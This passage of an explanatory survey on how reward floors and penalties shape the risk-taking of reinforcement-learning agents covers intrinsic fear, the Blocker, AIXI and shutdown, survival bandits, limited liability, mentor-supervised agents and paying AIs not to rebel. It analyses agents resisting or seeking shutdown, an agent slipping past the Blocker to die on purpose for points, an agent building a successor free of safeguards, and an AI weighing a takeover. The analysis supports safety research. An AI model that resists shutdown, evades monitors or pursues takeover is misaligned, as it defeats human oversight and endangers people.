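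An infinite penalty can leave an agent unable to compare risky options. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on transferring reasoning ability between language models, analyses a penalty that grows without limit. Its guarantee requires at least one policy that can satisfy the constraint completely. If there is none, every policy ends up with a value of minus infinity. With an infinite penalty, the delivery robot would rate the two routes as equally bad, although one is a hundred times safer. If staying put also carried even a slight risk, the robot would have no basis for choosing anything.

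Recent designs tend to combine moderate penalties with other methods. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter, a program that corrects another agent's dangerous actions. The filter receives 1 for each safe step and −1/(1 − γ) for a failure, which also ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is 100, the same size as the highest possible return. This penalty is modest, but the filter has little to gain from failing because its main job is to stay safe. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines penalties with entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. An agent that acts partly at random does better where most actions are harmless, so it has a reason to stay away from danger. In the paper's experiments, this made agents more resistant to disturbances.

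### Why agents repeat disasters they have learned to avoid

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2016) describes a problem that a larger penalty doesn't solve. The paper studies deep Q-networks, the type of agent that Mnih and colleagues had trained on Atari games. Such an agent stores its recent experiences in a buffer and trains its network on samples from it. Early on, the agent causes the disaster often, so the buffer contains many examples of it and the network learns to predict a very low return. The agent then starts to avoid the disaster, and newer experiences gradually replace the old examples in the buffer.

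The network keeps changing as it learns about other things. Once the buffer has no examples of the disaster left to correct it, the old prediction can drift until the dangerous action looks attractive again. The agent then has to cause another disaster to relearn how bad it is. Keeping every experience in the buffer forever only delays this, because disasters become an ever smaller share of the samples.

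Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that slopes upwards from left to right, and can move left or right on each turn. The reward for each turn is the player's height, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the game ends. The right strategy is to climb when low and turn back near the top. The deep Q-network soon learned this, but with further training it began to move right every time, and fell off. The rewards encourage this mistake because each step towards the right edge brings a slightly higher reward than the last.

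Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network that remembers danger. It works as follows:

1. The designer specifies which states count as catastrophes and chooses a fear radius k, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous.
2. When a catastrophe happens, the program copies the k states before it into a danger buffer. It puts earlier states, and states from uneventful play, into a separate safe buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every dangerous state.
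3. The second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. It learns to predict the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps.
4. The program subtracts a multiple of this probability from the figure that the main network is learning to predict.

The main network's training target becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest return that the main network predicts over all actions a′ available there. F(s′) is the fear model's probability, and λ (lambda) is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 40, a state with a 50% chance of catastrophe costs the agent 20. The agent pays this whenever it enters such a state, even if it then escapes, so the warning no longer depends on a steady supply of disasters.

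In the hill game, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games, while the ordinary deep Q-network kept falling. Training the ordinary network more often on stored catastrophes didn't help, which suggests that the danger zone around each catastrophe mattered as well as the memory of it.

The radius had to suit the task. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from severe danger. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 for Cart-Pole.

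They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe and using a fear factor of only 0.5. The agents with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three. In Asteroids they also lost fewer lives, and in Freeway they learned quickly, while the ordinary agent never scored within the time allowed. In Seaquest, both kinds of agent lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent could get more reward by trading lives for points, as one would expect if the penalty was too small.

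They proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε (epsilon), intrinsic fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. With ε at 0.05, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because the average reward can't fall by more than 1. Strong fear sacrifices little reward only when a good policy rarely needs to go near danger. That may be true of a car avoiding a cliff edge, but not of a surgeon or a power grid operator.

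*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues this line of work with agents that draw on a memory of past danger.

### Blocking the action and penalising the attempt

Intrinsic fear needs some catastrophes to learn from. Saunders and colleagues tried to avoid them from the start by having a human watch the agent and replace every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent was penalized for each attempt. They then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it took over the supervision after about four and a half hours.

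Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without supervision caused each catastrophe more than ten thousand times. With supervision, the agents playing Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well.

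For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but faced no blocking. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but never stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a supervised agent that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move:

| | Agent still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks actions partly at random | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
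| Agent always picks the action it rates highest | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice can't explain the attempts, because they became more frequent when the researchers removed the randomness but let learning continue. The agent's probability of making the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. This is strong evidence for the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described, from a different type of agent and with a penalty larger than anything the agent could earn.

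Saunders and colleagues' agent is only partly danger-aware. It is penalized for its own attempts to cause a catastrophe, so it learns to refuse the dangerous shortcut. But it isn't penalized for catastrophes that others cause, so it has no reason to put a safeguard in place. This is an advantage for the argument about roles, because the agent has no motive to take control in order to prevent disasters, but it is a serious gap for the argument about depth.

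The Blocker did less well in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets the player repeat an easy part of the first level and collect more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen, wait in the corner and let the Coyote catch it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, probably because its training data contained no similar images, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The penalty didn't help because the agent received it only for actions that the Blocker detected. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training data, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for unsupervised agents.

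Human labour is the other obstacle. The total time is how long a person takes to judge one observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Training the Blocker takes longer when the agent already avoids most catastrophes, because a person must judge more observations to find each attempt. If the agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, the same work would take 110 days.

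Newer systems hand more of this work to software. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a program to supervise physical robots as they learn. The program decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, with a human as a last resort. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the agent's probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set limit throughout training. The method requires advance knowledge of which states are unsafe and how the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching them.

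### Disasters that nobody has labelled

All these methods need a way to recognise a catastrophe. Massiani et al. and Nangue Tasse et al. take the list of failures as given. Lipton et al. require less, since their program only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. That works in a game, where the agent can lose as many lives as it needs, but it is no use against a catastrophe that can only happen once.

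The method that Saunders and colleagues propose requires a human who can see the catastrophe coming and stop it at the last moment. They chose examples that meet this condition, and they note that many failures don't. When an agent loses a point in Pong, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and a human who steps in at the end can't undo it. A slow disaster in the real world poses the same problem, and few people may agree on which action was catastrophic.

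Rare disasters are also hard to train against. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) points out that training improves an agent's average performance over the situations its designer chose, so the agent can do badly in unlikely situations that a better policy would survive. If a situation comes up once in a million episodes, a penalty of 10,000 lowers the average return by only 0.01. Training therefore does little to correct the mistake, even if the designer has labelled the disaster correctly.

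An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions might avoid disasters it has never experienced. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) partly achieves this. It learns from recordings that contain few violations, uses several learned models to simulate what could follow a given state, and penalizes the state if any simulated future is unsafe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also lowers the value of actions that its recordings don't cover, which makes the agent less likely to try anything unfamiliar.

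These methods reduce the number of disasters an agent must experience, but the designer still has to specify what counts as a disaster. The 2026 method needs a function that marks each simulated state as safe or unsafe. If that function does not account for floods, the agent can simulate a flood in detail and still treat it as safe.

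## Agents whose losses end at shutdown or ruin

An agent can have a reward floor that nobody chose. Once it is switched off, it receives no more rewards, good or bad. If it goes bankrupt, it may never have to pay the rest of its debts. In both cases the agent's losses stop, but the damage to other people may continue.

### Missing probability in AIXI

The most precise work on shutdown concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler environments more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to prove theorems about very capable agents. Ebtekar and Cohen's pessimistic agent builds on it.

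AIXI treats each possible environment as a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them in its calculations. Its probabilities for the next input can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one input a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 for no input.

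*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In this framework, an agent is a rule that turns a history of actions and inputs into the next action, so if the next input never comes, the agent never acts again.

Death then counts as a reward of zero, even though no designer chose that value. If the two inputs above lead to returns of 50 and 20, the action is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 36. The missing 0.1 of probability adds nothing to the sum, just as if it led to a state where the reward is always 0. Martin and colleagues proved that every policy has the same value whether death is modeled as missing probability or as a move to such a state.

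They then considered an agent that knows its true environment and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. That action is worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent never takes it as long as some other action has a chance of earning a reward above 0. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, and every reward the agent can receive is below 0, all its other actions are worth less than 0, so it takes the fatal action as soon as it can.

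### Moving the zero

Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first range into the second. Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 per step in job A or 0.5 in job B, with a discount factor of 0.99:

| Option | Original return | Return after subtracting 1 from each reward |
|---|---|---|
| Job A forever | 60 | −40 |
| Job B forever | 50 | −50 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

An immortal agent picks job A in both columns, because the subtraction lowers the value of both jobs by 100. But the value of shutdown stays at 0, so shutdown moves from the worst option to the best, as it does whenever the designer subtracts more than 0.6.

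The designer can prevent the reversal by including shutdown in the environment as a state with its own reward and subtracting 1 from that reward too. Shutdown would then give a reward of −1 per step, or −100 in total, and would be the worst option again.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, make the same point with a slot machine that loses the player between 0 and 1 dollars on every play, so the player should quit immediately. They mainly study a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's total reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. The original measure allowed rewards from 0 to 1, and they extended it to punishments as low as −1. An agent that skilfully collects punishments then has negative intelligence. For suitable choices of the programming language that defines simplicity, if an agent is changed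 to treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards, only the sign of its score changes, and an agent that ignores rewards scores 0.

### No agent learns from its own death

An agent's caution about death also depends on how likely it thinks death is. AIXI has to learn this probability from experience. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimate of the danger on the path it follows tends towards zero as it continues to survive, even if the true danger stays the same.

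Suppose an agent starts out thinking its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous environment is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An agent that has survived that long therefore lowers its probability that the environment is dangerous from 50% to about 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step falls from 5% to about 1%. If the environment is dangerous, the agent has become more confident that it is safe and less accurate about the risk, and the only observation that could have corrected it was its own death.

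The same doesn't apply to dangers that the agent avoids. If it always walks away from a cliff, it gets no evidence about jumping and can keep expecting a jump to kill it.

An agent with a single life has to predict fatal mistakes because it can't learn from making one. This limits what a very negative reward for shutdown could achieve. If the agent underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, the expected penalty is a tenth of what the designer intended.

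### Death or ignorance

The missing probability may have nothing to do with death, because a program that stops predicting could just be a bad predictor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of dying. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of sharing the missing probability among possible futures and values its policy by the one that gives the lowest expected value. It calculates this with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that don't add up to 1.

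If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst future pays 0 forever, and both interpretations give the same value. They differ when the lowest reward is something else. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends without a payment. The first reward counts for 1/2 of its amount, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on. They work out the values in the first row of this table, and the other rows follow from their definitions:

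| Interpretation and rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, rewards of 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, rewards of −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards of 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, rewards of −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the death interpretation, subtracting 3 from each reward makes the agent switch from the safe action to the perilous one. Under the ignorance interpretation, it chooses action 2 with or without the subtraction, because the worst future still gives the lowest reward at every step, and that reward shifts with the others. The position of zero therefore no longer matters, and an agent with only negative rewards would have no incentive to stop receiving inputs, since it would expect the lowest possible rewards to follow.

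However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Another option is to scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, so the agent would ignore the missing probability. Whether AIXI seeks, avoids or ignores shutdown therefore depends on a mathematical convention as well as on the rewards.

### Gambling on the edge of ruin

If an agent can go bankrupt, its reward floor changes as it wins and loses. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, using a model called a survival bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions that each have fixed odds of various rewards. A survival bandit adds a budget that rises or falls by the amount of each reward, and the game ends for good if the budget reaches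 zero. A loss larger than the budget only empties it, so an agent with a budget of b has a reward floor of −b on that turn.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The user ends the conversation if the total reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. With one round left and a budget of 10, the expected rewards are:

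| Action | Possible results | Full losses | Losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The cap makes the detailed answer look best, even though it is the only answer that risks a very bad result. With one round left, the assistant prefers the detailed answer at any budget below 50.

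With many rounds left, ruin also costs the agent all its future rewards, and this pushes the other way. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved results for three kinds of situation:

- With a small budget and little time left, the agent is reckless. It compares actions by their possible gains and ignores how bad the losses could be.
- With a small budget and a long future, the agent is cautious, and may give up a good deal of reward to improve its chance of survival. At low budgets, the assistant keeps asking for more detail to build up goodwill slowly. It stops risking the detailed answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.
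- With a large budget, the agent simply picks the action with the highest expected reward. A budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round is enough to guarantee this.

So an agent near ruin can be too careful or too careless, depending on how far ahead it looks.

In a second example, a player chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin has an average payoff of zero, so a player who pays all debts should always choose silver. But a player who starts with $1, plays three rounds and never has to pay a debt does better to start with gold, with an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver.

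The researchers tested five language models on this game in 2025. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, chose gold when the game had three rounds and silver when it had ten. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason in this way, chose silver in both games.

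The paper offers these answers as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. The prompt also didn't specify what happens to a player who owes $9. If the player must pay, starting with gold leaves an expected $2 and starting with silver leaves $4. The models that chose gold may only have assumed that the debt disappears, and their choices don't show what they would do if the loss fell on a real person.

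### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

If the assistant's detailed answer harms the user far more than losing the conversation does, lowering the reward for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −10,000 changes nothing for an assistant with a budget of 10. It still loses 10, just as an agent trained on clipped rewards still loses 1.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safe alternative more attractive instead. In the example, asking for more detail is worth 1 and the detailed answer is worth 9, so the assistant will ask if it gets a bonus of more than 8 when the user is neutral. This works because the two actions have no results in common. A bonus for a satisfied user would not make the assistant switch from the detailed answer to the moderate one, since it would benefit both. The designer could still favour the moderate answer, but only by rewarding the assistant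 when the user is dissatisfied.

Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more future reward to lose. The extra time it must plan for before it prefers the safer action grows with the value of the future and shrinks as the difference in survival chances between the two actions grows. If that difference is small, the agent may have to plan very far ahead.

The paper assumes that the designer can reward or penalise results but not actions. If the designer can also see the action, a much simpler remedy is to penalise giving the detailed answer. A penalty of just over 1 would make the moderate answer look better, because the assistant incurs it in the 95% of cases where the detailed answer goes well.

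### Losses that fall on other people

Economists call protection of this kind limited liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when people or companies can cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs them $30,000. A power company with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

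Shavell showed that this leads people to take up dangerous activities too readily and to take too little care while doing them. Suppose a builder has $40,000 and could cause an accident that costs $100,000. Precautions that take effort worth $1,000 would lower the risk from 3% to 1%. They would reduce the expected harm by $2,000 but the builder's own expected payment by only $800, so the builder skips them. An agent with a shallow floor declines the safeguard described in the first section for the same reason.

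The type of law affects whether the builder takes precautions. Under strict liability, the builder pays for every accident. Under a negligence rule, the builder pays only for accidents that happen without proper precautions. Taking precautions then costs $1,000 and removes the whole expected payment of $1,200, so the builder takes them. This resembles penalising an agent's careless action rather than its result. However, the negligence rule also fails if the builder has very little to lose.

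In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell compared two further remedies. The first admits people to a dangerous activity only if they have enough assets. This keeps out those with the least reason to be careful, much as a company might refuse to let an agent run a power grid if the most it could lose is small. It also keeps out some people who would do more good than harm. Shavell found that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm a person could cause.

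The other remedy is compulsory insurance. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm faces an expected payment of only $1,000. Cover of $500,000 adds a premium of $5,000, which the person pays whether or not an accident happens. If the insurer can see how careful its customers are, it can charge careless ones more. If it can't, insurance may make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage and the premium leaves them with less to lose.

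The fear penalty that Lipton and colleagues subtract works somewhat like an insurance premium, since it applies even if nothing goes wrong. It can therefore influence an agent that would not survive to bear the losses from a disaster. But like an insurer, the designer needs a reliable way to judge the risk in advance.

### Wanting shutdown and resisting it

An agent that assigns shutdown a value of zero compares it with the return it expects from continuing to run. It has a reason to resist shutdown if that return is positive and to seek it if the return is negative. The effect of a large negative reward on the expected return depends on how likely the agent thinks that reward is, so the reward's size alone doesn't determine whether the agent prefers shutdown.

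Suppose that at each step an agent earns 1 and faces a small risk of a disaster worth −10,000, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the agent expects to lose about 9 per step, and carrying on is worth about −900. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, it expects to gain about 0.9 per step, and carrying on is worth about 90. With the same floor in both cases, shutdown is attractive only in the first.

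With a floor of zero, continuing to run is never worth less than shutdown. The agent earning 0.6 per step in job A would lose 60 if shut down, so it will accept any loss of reward below 60 to keep running. It will resist only if it can influence whether people switch it off. Its motive to resist is also weaker if it cares little about the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same job is worth only 1.2.

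Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard against superintelligence. An agent that prefers death because its rewards are negative would destroy itself as soon as it could, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this would not require anyone to define and enforce a forbidden line. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. It might do something alarming to make people switch it off.

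A danger-aware agent can also prefer to shut down just when people need it. Suppose a city faces a 1% chance of a flood, which the agent counts as −10,000. By working on the flood defences, the agent could lower the risk to 0.1% and earn 5 from its other work. Staying on is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and shutdown is worth 0, so the agent prefers shutdown. Shutting down makes the expected damage 90 worse by the agent's own measure, but the agent doesn't count a flood that happens after it is off. This is another case of limited liability, and a deeper floor makes the problem worse.

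The designer could try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it a final reward equal to what it expects to receive by carrying on. In job A, that would be 60. The agent resists shutdown if the final reward is too small and seeks shutdown if it is too large. The right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects change, so a fixed reward won't work for long.

Alternatively, the designer could make the agent count disasters that happen after its shutdown. Leaving the city would then be worth −100, so the agent would stay and work on the defences. But it would also have a reason to resist people who wanted to switch it off, even if it had overestimated its ability to prevent the flood.

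## Agents that expect a loss they never receive

An agent whose utility is already near its maximum has little to gain from a gamble and a lot to lose. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to keep an agent in that position. In the first, the agent believes a huge loss is possible, although its designers never inflict one. In the second, each extra dollar is worth less to the agent than the one before, so a small salary takes it most of the way to its maximum utility.

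### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen call their design the Golden Handcuffs agent. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could range from −L to 1. The designers have to build in this belief from the start, because an agent that learned about penalties only by receiving them would never acquire it.

The agent is a version of AIXI, so it gives simpler environments more weight. The value of a plan is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, so a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1, and a reward of −L forever has a value of −L.

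Suppose a familiar routine pays 0.9 per step. A new scheme would pay 1 per step, but with probability p it would instead give the lowest possible reward forever. An agent that thinks the lowest reward is 0 values the scheme at 1 − p, so it accepts any risk below 10%. An agent that thinks the lowest reward is −99 values the scheme at 1 − 100p, so it refuses any risk above 0.1%.

This preference for the familiar is only part of the design. The agent also has one or more mentors, which are trusted human or AI policies that can take over its decisions. At each step when no mentor is already in charge, the program does the following:

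1. It calculates the value of the agent's best available plan. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With a small probability η (eta), it picks a mentor at random and hands over control for a longer stretch of H steps.
3. If neither of these happens, the agent takes the action it rates highest.

The random handovers let the agent learn from the mentors' exploration. An agent that never tries anything new can miss good strategies, but one that explores freely will eventually try actions it cannot recover from.

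In Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule, a random handover to a mentor begins at step t with probability η = t^(−1/3) and lasts H = ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time that mentors are in charge therefore shrinks, but slowly. With γ at 0.99, a random handover at step one million begins with probability 0.01 and lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. By step one trillion, their share is about 4%.

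### Why novelty lowers the predicted value

Like AIXI, the Golden Handcuffs agent becomes more confident that keeping to its routine is safe. But it also considers environments that behave exactly as its own has so far until some event E happens for the first time, and then give a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent experiences before E is evidence against such an environment, so when it is about to cause E, its past good rewards are no evidence about what will happen next.

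The shorter the program needed to describe E, the more weight the agent gives this possibility. A short program can describe "the agent deletes a file for the first time", so the corresponding environment has a fairly large weight, while the environment for an event that takes pages to describe has almost none.

If the probability of receiving −L forever is p, the agent's value is at most (1 − p) × 1 − p × L, which equals 1 − (L + 1)p. When p is at least 2/(L + 1), this bound is −1 or lower, which forces a handover. The threshold is 0.02 for L = 99 and 0.0002 for L = 9,999.

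Theorem 5 of the paper turns this into a guarantee about novelty. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly the present moment. The stopping probability M is the chance that a program made of random bits does this. It is high when a short program can pick out the present moment, for example as the first time that something happened. The theorem says that for some constant C,

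if M ≥ C/(L + 1), then the value of the best plan is at most −1,

so a mentor acts instead of the agent. When the agent does act, the action it chooses always leads to a history with M below C/(L + 1).

The proof constructs the feared environment by combining any program that has predicted the past correctly with a program that halts now, then adding an instruction to give a reward of −L from the moment the second program halts. The combined program fits all the evidence, so the agent must give it some weight, and multiplying that weight by L + 1 is enough to lower the value to −1.

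Corollary 6 restates the result in terms of events. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether E has just happened. With a different constant C, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

then the agent never takes an action that causes E until a mentor has caused it first. If the mentors never cause a particular catastrophe, neither does the agent.

The methods that penalise catastrophes all require someone to define what counts as one. Here the designer doesn't have to name E, because the guarantee covers every sufficiently simple event at once. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that a mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the human overseer in Saunders and colleagues' experiments had to recognise every catastrophic one.

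However, the floor must be extremely deep for all but the simplest events. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L must be about a million, and each extra bit doubles it, so at 30 bits L must be about a billion. Harms that are hard to define, such as a gradual loss of trust between two countries, would need a far deeper floor than that. The paper gives no value for C, which depends on the programming language that defines simplicity.

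The protection also ends once E has happened enough times. The agent can be responsible for the nth occurrence of E only if n log²(n + 1) is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C), with logarithms to base 2. If the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors must have caused the first 36 occurrences. After that, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may treat E as an ordinary event.

### What a deeper floor costs

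A deeper floor makes the agent hand over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less, over its whole life, is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to its true environment. The limit is finite because false alarms correct themselves. Whenever the agent expects a good chance of a negative reward soon and doesn't receive one, it shifts weight away from the environments that predicted it. The limit grows with L because a deeper floor lets a smaller chance of disaster trigger a handover, and it takes the agent longer to rule out smaller chances.

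Theorem 1 concerns performance. It says that if the real rewards are never negative, then for every ε above zero,

(expected number of the first T steps at which the agent falls short of the best mentor by ε or more) / T^(2/3 + ε) → 0 as T grows.

The comparison at each step is between how well the agent can expect to do from then on and how well it could expect to do if a mentor took over for good. Mentors that the program almost never picks are excluded. Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the agent eventually matches or beats each of the remaining mentors almost all the time.

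"Eventually" can be a very long time. The paper also gives an explicit limit on the sum of the squared shortfalls. For a single mentor, the largest term in this limit is 4(L + 2)² ln(1/w) T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the limit is informative only when it is smaller than T. The table assumes one mentor, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰.

| | L = 99 | L = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of −L forever that forces a handover | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
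| Limit on expected safety handovers | about 69,000 steps | about 6.9 million steps |
| Steps before the performance limit becomes informative | about 4 × 10¹⁶ | about 4 × 10²⁸ |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do far better. But the assumption about w is generous, since it means a program of about ten bits describes the whole environment. If the description took a million bits, the limit on safety handovers for L = 99 would be about 6.9 billion steps.

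### Limits of the design

The −L in this design measures unfamiliarity, not harm. The agent refuses the shortcut from the first section if nobody has taken it before, but it refuses a harmless new recipe just as firmly. It also has no particular incentive to buy a safeguard. If a flood threatens and nobody has dealt with one before, the most we can expect is that the agent will hand over to a mentor.

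That is a gap for the argument for depth, but it fits the argument about roles surprisingly well. A deep floor normally gives an agent a reason to seize control of a power grid to prevent disasters. But seizing the grid would be new to this agent, so a deeper floor makes it more likely to leave the decision to a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. No computer can run the agent. They hope that neural networks' bias toward simple explanations will make an approximation possible, but they report no experiments, and they say that only experiments can show whether the trade-off between safety and performance is acceptable. The agent also avoids novelty even when it is good. It may be unable to bring about an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, which matters most in an emergency where it would have to outperform its mentors.

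The safety guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves. This is difficult because a mentor has to take over in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have created. A person who operates safely in normal conditions may not do so when given control without warning.

The last problem they raise is that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be powerless to stop. Building a first successor would be new to the agent, so it should be wary of doing so, but only if a short program can recognise a successor. A script that the agent writes to save work might gradually grow into a successor.

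The design simplifies one from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism* (2020). Ebtekar and Cohen describe that earlier agent as cautious because it assumed the worst among several models of the world, not because its designers had stretched its reward scale. It decided when to consult its mentor by Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent would match one mentor in the long run, but not how quickly. Their safety guarantee was also looser, because it depended on the environment's complexity.

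The older paper goes further on one point by showing how to adapt the agent's beliefs to guard against events that a program can recognise quickly. This makes the agent computable in principle, though still very slow. The paper also explains that an agent's confidence that it will *never* receive a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid this problem because their agent discounts the future, so it only needs to be confident about the next stretch of time.

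### Paying an agent not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) addresses the fear that an AI with the wrong goals will try to take over the world because it has nothing to lose. It proposes paying AIs for their work, letting them spend the money as they like after some vetting, and training them to be satisfied with small sums. Elliott Thornley, who defends the proposal in published replies to critics, describes it as a failsafe. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, and the payments would matter only if that failed.

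The AI would have the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth, including the present value of its future pay, and α (alpha) sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With α at 0.01 and wealth in dollars:

| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| The whole universe | just under 1 |
| $800 | 0.9997 |
| $394 | 0.98 |
| $100 | 0.63 |
| $0 | 0 |
| −$500 | −147 |
| −$2,000 | about −485 million |

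The scale has an upper limit but no lower limit. An AI with $800 can gain at most 0.0003 on it from further wealth, but would lose 0.9997, about 3,000 times as much, if its wealth fell to zero.

Economists call this form constant absolute risk aversion. Adding the same sum to every outcome of every option multiplies all the differences in utility by the same factor, which leaves the AI's choices unchanged. An AI that saves up a million dollars therefore takes the same gambles as it did when it had one dollar.

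Forethought's main example is an AI that thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring enormous wealth, with a utility of about 1, and failure would leave it with $0. The rebellion is therefore worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates instead, it expects to receive the promised payment x with a probability of only 51%, because it doesn't fully trust people to pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

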